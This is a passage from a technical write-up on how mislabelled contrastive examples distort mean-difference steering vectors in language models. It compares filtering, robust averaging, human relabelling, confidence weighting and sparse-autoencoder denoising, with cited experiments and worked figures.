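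A filter that drops 30% of 1,000 examples raises the effective sample size from 360 to 567 if it cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, but lowers it from 810 to 645 if it cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%. When the error rate starts at 5%, dropping 30% of the data always reduces the effective size, since even 700 perfectly labelled examples are fewer than 810. A filter that removes every error can drop up to a fraction 4ρ(1 − ρ) of the data without reducing the effective size, where ρ is the original error rate. This limit is 19% of the data at a 5% error rate and 64% at 20%.

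El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, describe a filter by the chance k that it keeps a correctly labelled example and the chance w that it keeps a mislabelled one. In these terms, filtering n examples leaves an effective sample size of

n[k(1 − ρ) − wρ]² / [k(1 − ρ) + wρ]

If answers without the intended trait count as mislabelled, Geng and colleagues' filter has k = 0.82 and w = 0.37. For 1,000 answers, the formula gives the following results.

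| Labels wrong before filtering | Labels wrong after filtering | Effective size, unfiltered | Effective size, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 810 | 725 |
| 10% | 5% | 640 | 634 |
| 20% | 10% | 360 | 464 |
| 40% | 23% | 40 | 185 |

At an error rate of about 10%, this filter neither improves nor worsens the direction's accuracy. For a trait that the model reliably shows when prompted, keeping every answer would give a slightly more accurate direction.

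El Firdoussi and colleagues tested filters by fine-tuning Falcon 2-11B Instruct, an open-weight model, to give safe answers. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers from a human-preference dataset and added up to 35,000 synthetic pairs. They swapped the safe and less safe answers in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs. With a strong filter, which kept 90% of the correct pairs and 20% of the swapped ones, safety improved steadily as they added data. With a weak filter, which kept half of each kind and so was equivalent to random deletion, safety fell and recovered only with very large amounts. At 10% swaps, the formula gives an effective size of 752 per 1,000 pairs for the strong filter, 320 for the weak one and 640 for no filter.

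Any filter fails if it keeps more wrong labels than correct ones. This happens when the original error rate exceeds k/(k + w), where k is the fraction of correct labels the filter keeps and w is the fraction of wrong labels it keeps. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) derived this threshold for unlimited data, where accuracy changes abruptly as the error rate crosses it. El Firdoussi and colleagues showed that the change is gradual when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples.

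### How a filter can turn the vector

The filtering rule assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. Suppose all the labels are correct, but the judge used as a filter is biased by tone, as in the earlier example, and discards 40 of the 100 hesitant positives and 40 of the 100 confident negatives. The vector then changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), a turn of 14 degrees. If the same judge had assigned the labels, the vector would have turned 34 degrees.

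Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this kind of bias in Gemma 3 12B, which they used to judge whether a smaller model steered towards "evil" produced outputs showing that concept. The judge counted outputs with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A filter based on it would let gloomy texts into the positive group. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to include examples of related concepts that should not count. They doubt that replacing yes-or-no answers with continuous scores would solve the problem alone, since the same judge might still give weakly related words a substantial score.

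A stricter filter can add more bias. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) models activations as a single normally distributed cloud with equal variance in every direction. A plane divides the true classes, and the labeller and the judge may each use a plane tilted away from it. A judge whose direction is 30 degrees off gets one text in six wrong. If the labels are correct and the filter drops every text whose label this judge disputes, the vector turns 15 degrees, halfway to the judge's direction. If the filter also drops all texts within one standard deviation of the judge's boundary, the vector turns 29 degrees, almost as far as if the judge had labelled every text.

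The same effect helps when the judge is more accurate than the labels. If the labeller is 30 degrees off and the judge is perfect, the strict filter leaves the vector only 1 degree from the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues proved a related result for a classifier trained on plentiful data. When selecting a given number of examples, it is best to keep the clearest cases if the labels are poor and the judge is excellent, but the hardest cases if both are excellent. Real activations may form two separate clusters with few texts near the boundary, in which case a strict filter would change the direction less.

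### Evidence on curated contrastive data

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether mean-difference vectors for refusal improve when examples are selected using scores that estimate how likely each example is to have been in the model's training data. They built each vector from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, then measured the share of test prompts on which at least one multiplier produced the intended response. They averaged this share over steering towards and away from refusal.

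| Examples used | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked, depending on the score | 0.974 to 0.979 | 0.489 to 0.885 |
| Bottom-ranked, depending on the score | 0.941 to 0.973 | 0.915 to 0.937 |
| Random subsets, average | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

For Tülu, whose training data included many of the candidate examples, the top-ranked examples did about as well as random subsets, which ranged from 0.949 to 0.981. For Llama, which was not known to have trained on any of the candidates, the top-ranked examples did worse than random ones.

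This tests selection rather than error removal, because the scores don't measure whether a label is correct, but the result illustrates the same risk. Bodin and colleagues derive how much selection should help when some examples come from an unsuitable source. If half of the examples do, and selection keeps 10% of those and 80% of the rest, the bias in each group's mean falls to 22% of its original size. The derivation assumes that selection doesn't shift the mean of either kind of example. The researchers take the Llama results as a hint that selection helps only when the shift it introduces is much smaller than the one it removes.

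Correcting labels won't fix a dataset whose prompts elicit something other than the intended trait. On Tülu, the source of the examples mattered more than their ranking. With 128 examples per side, vectors from seven safety datasets scored between 0.730 and 0.990. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the performance of linear probes for deception depended mainly on the choice of contrasting instructions.

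### Robust averages

A robust average limits how far unusual examples can pull the mean. Anderson and colleagues tried four of them in place of the ordinary group means:

- The Lee–Valiant estimator identifies the central part of the data and gives points outside it less weight the further away they are.
- Median-of-means splits the data into chunks, averages each chunk and takes the median of those averages in each coordinate.
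- Quantum entropy scoring looks for directions with suspiciously high variance and removes the points that contribute most to it.
- Coordinate-wise pruning ignores extreme values in each coordinate.

With up to 30% of pairs swapped, the Lee–Valiant estimator brought steering close to the level of the clean vector. At 40% it helped less. It restored much of the vector's lost length but barely changed its cosine with the clean vector. This is expected when errors are random, because giving mislabelled examples less weight lowers the contamination rates, which lengthens the vector, but can't remove the sampling error that causes the remaining change in direction.

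The estimator also worked with up to 30% random text, and it reduced the harm from pairs that showed an opposed behaviour. It was less reliable with pairs from a related behaviour, and sometimes turned the vector further towards that behaviour because it treated correct examples as outliers.

The other three methods did consistently worse on data containing an opposed behaviour, and most gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers at all. Robustly averaging the pair differences usually worked less well than robustly averaging each group separately. In the rerun with 8,068 examples, the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of the damage.

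Anderson and colleagues blame activations that are not normally distributed and, probably, datasets with more dimensions than examples. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) show how much the number of dimensions can matter. They estimated the mean of 500 artificial points, 10% of them outliers, in 500 dimensions. The ordinary mean was off by 2.5, and standard quantum entropy scoring was off by 20.8. When they raised the scoring method's threshold to allow for sampling error in so many dimensions, its error fell to 1.0, about what the clean points alone would give.

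Mislabelled examples are also hard to filter out by distance, because each one is an ordinary member of the other class. In the 225-dimensional example with 20% errors, a correctly labelled example typically lies 15.0 from its group's mean and a mislabelled one 15.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for both. Dropping the most distant 20% of examples would remove about 26% of the mislabelled ones and 19% of the correct ones. The error rate would fall only to 18.5%, and the direction would get worse according to the filtering rule.

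Searching for high-variance directions does no better here. In a group of 500 examples, mislabelling raises the largest variance in any direction to about 3.2, but Anderson and Phillips's adjusted threshold is 4.5, so the method would find nothing. Mislabelled examples stand out only if the classes are far apart relative to the spread within them. That may have been true of the multiple-choice data on which the Lee–Valiant estimator worked, since the small change in cosine for survival instinct also implied little spread within the classes.

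Theoretical guarantees have similar limits. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) analyse methods that repeatedly reweight the examples. Their error bound adds a contamination term to the sampling term for a clean dataset, √(tr(Σ)/n). When the covariance is unknown, the contamination term is about σ√ε, where ε is the share of outliers and σ is the standard deviation in the highest-variance direction. Mislabelling shifts an ordinary mean by ε‖Δ‖. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed error is therefore smaller than the ordinary mean's only if ‖Δ‖ is above σ/√ε, or 2.2σ when 20% of labels are wrong. The guarantee also requires trimming less than one third of the examples.

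Some methods limit each example's influence in advance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) averages gradients over contrastive examples and scales each gradient to length 1 so that none dominates. Scaling pair differences the same way would limit the effect of unusually large ones, but a swapped pair would count as much as a correct one, so the average would still shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ.

### Relabelling a small sample

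Correcting the vector's length without retuning the multiplier requires the contamination rate of each labelled group, meaning the fraction of its examples that are mislabelled. The simplest way to estimate these rates is to have people relabel a random sample from each group. If they find 20 errors in 100 positives and 20 in 100 negatives, the vector keeps about 0.60 of its length, with a standard error of 0.06. Dividing the vector by 0.60 restores its length.

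Researchers can also start from a judge's flip rates, measured on texts that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for the true share of positives:

π = (q − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Here q is the share of texts that the judge labels positive. The earlier conversion formulas then give a and b. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review items and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its flip rates were about 13% for similar pairs and 3% for dissimilar ones. If a trait judge mislabelled 13% of positive texts and 3% of negative ones, and labelled 30% of all texts positive, the true share would be 32% and the vector would keep 87% of its length.

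If that judge labelled only 5% of texts positive, the estimate would be 0.37, but it would be almost useless because three errors in 94 are also compatible with a false-positive rate of 5%, in which case every labelled positive could be false. For rare traits, sampling the labelled positives directly is much safer.

Researchers can reuse flip rates on new datasets if the judge's error rates stay the same. The study of AI reviewers applied its rates to 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between human reviewers, which the checked sample did not contain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction based on these rates becomes unstable when 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is small. Flip rates also allow the textbook loss correction, but in high dimensions that can do more harm than good.

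Relabelled examples can correct a systematic turn as well. The same paper describes PPI++, a method that combines a few human labels with many judge labels to estimate an average. Applied to trait directions, it would give

corrected vector = v_human + λ(v_judge on all texts − v_judge on the relabelled texts)

where v_human comes from the human labels on a random sample. The judge's bias appears in both terms in the brackets and cancels on average, so the result has no systematic turn if the human labels are correct. The factor λ controls how much the judge's labels contribute. With random errors, unlimited judge-labelled texts and the best λ, which is about 1 − 2ρ, m human labels are worth m/(4ρ(1 − ρ)). So 200 human labels would do the work of about 1,050 if the judge errs 5% of the time, but only about 310 if it errs 20% of the time.

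If researchers know what biases the judge, they can compare only texts that are alike in that respect, which requires no human labels. In the tone example, they would average one vector computed from the confident texts and one from the hesitant texts. Within each tone, the errors occur at a fixed rate for each class, so the result, (1.43, 0), is shorter than the clean vector but points the same way. Xenos and colleagues apply the same principle when they remove a known topic direction.

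Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If three judges each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. *RoPoLL* (2026) combines judges' scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. This median withstands arbitrary scores from a minority of the judges. If all the judges share a preference for long answers, neither voting nor taking a median can remove it.

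### Weighting examples by confidence

Weighting reduces the influence of doubtful examples rather than dropping them all, as filtering does. If an example's label has probability p of being wrong, the weight that minimises the direction's random rotation is proportional to 1 − 2p. This weight falls from its full value when the label is certainly right to zero when the label is no better than a coin toss. The effective sample size is then the sum of (1 − 2p)² over all examples.

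Weighting examples by the reliability of their labels can work better than dropping the doubtful ones. Suppose half of 1,000 labels have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 30% chance. Treating all the labels equally gives an effective size of 462, and dropping the doubtful half gives 461. Weighting the two halves by 0.96 and 0.40 gives 541. Weighting works only if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. A judge that is overconfident about long answers would add a length component to the direction, as it would when used as a filter.

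*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that graded labels worked clearly better than yes-or-no labels, and that one version of the method successfully steered more than 90% of 512 concepts. The graded labels measure how much a token attends to the prefix that introduces the concept, so they reflect how active the concept is at that token rather than how likely the label is to be correct.

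### Removing irrelevant features

Some methods described as denoising don't target wrong labels. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) break each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder. They keep the features whose averages differ most between the labelled groups, rebuild the activations from those features and subtract the means as usual.

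In Llama-3.1-8B, the best of four settings raised the success rate of mean-difference steering from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for coordination with other AIs, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Each rate is based on 50 prompts, and selecting the best setting somewhat overstates its performance.

The method may reduce random turning by discarding features that differ only through sampling error. It doesn't undo the shortening, which affects every feature equally, and it may not correct a systematic turn. If a labeller mistakes confidence for the trait, confidence becomes one of the features that differ most between the labelled groups, so the method keeps it.
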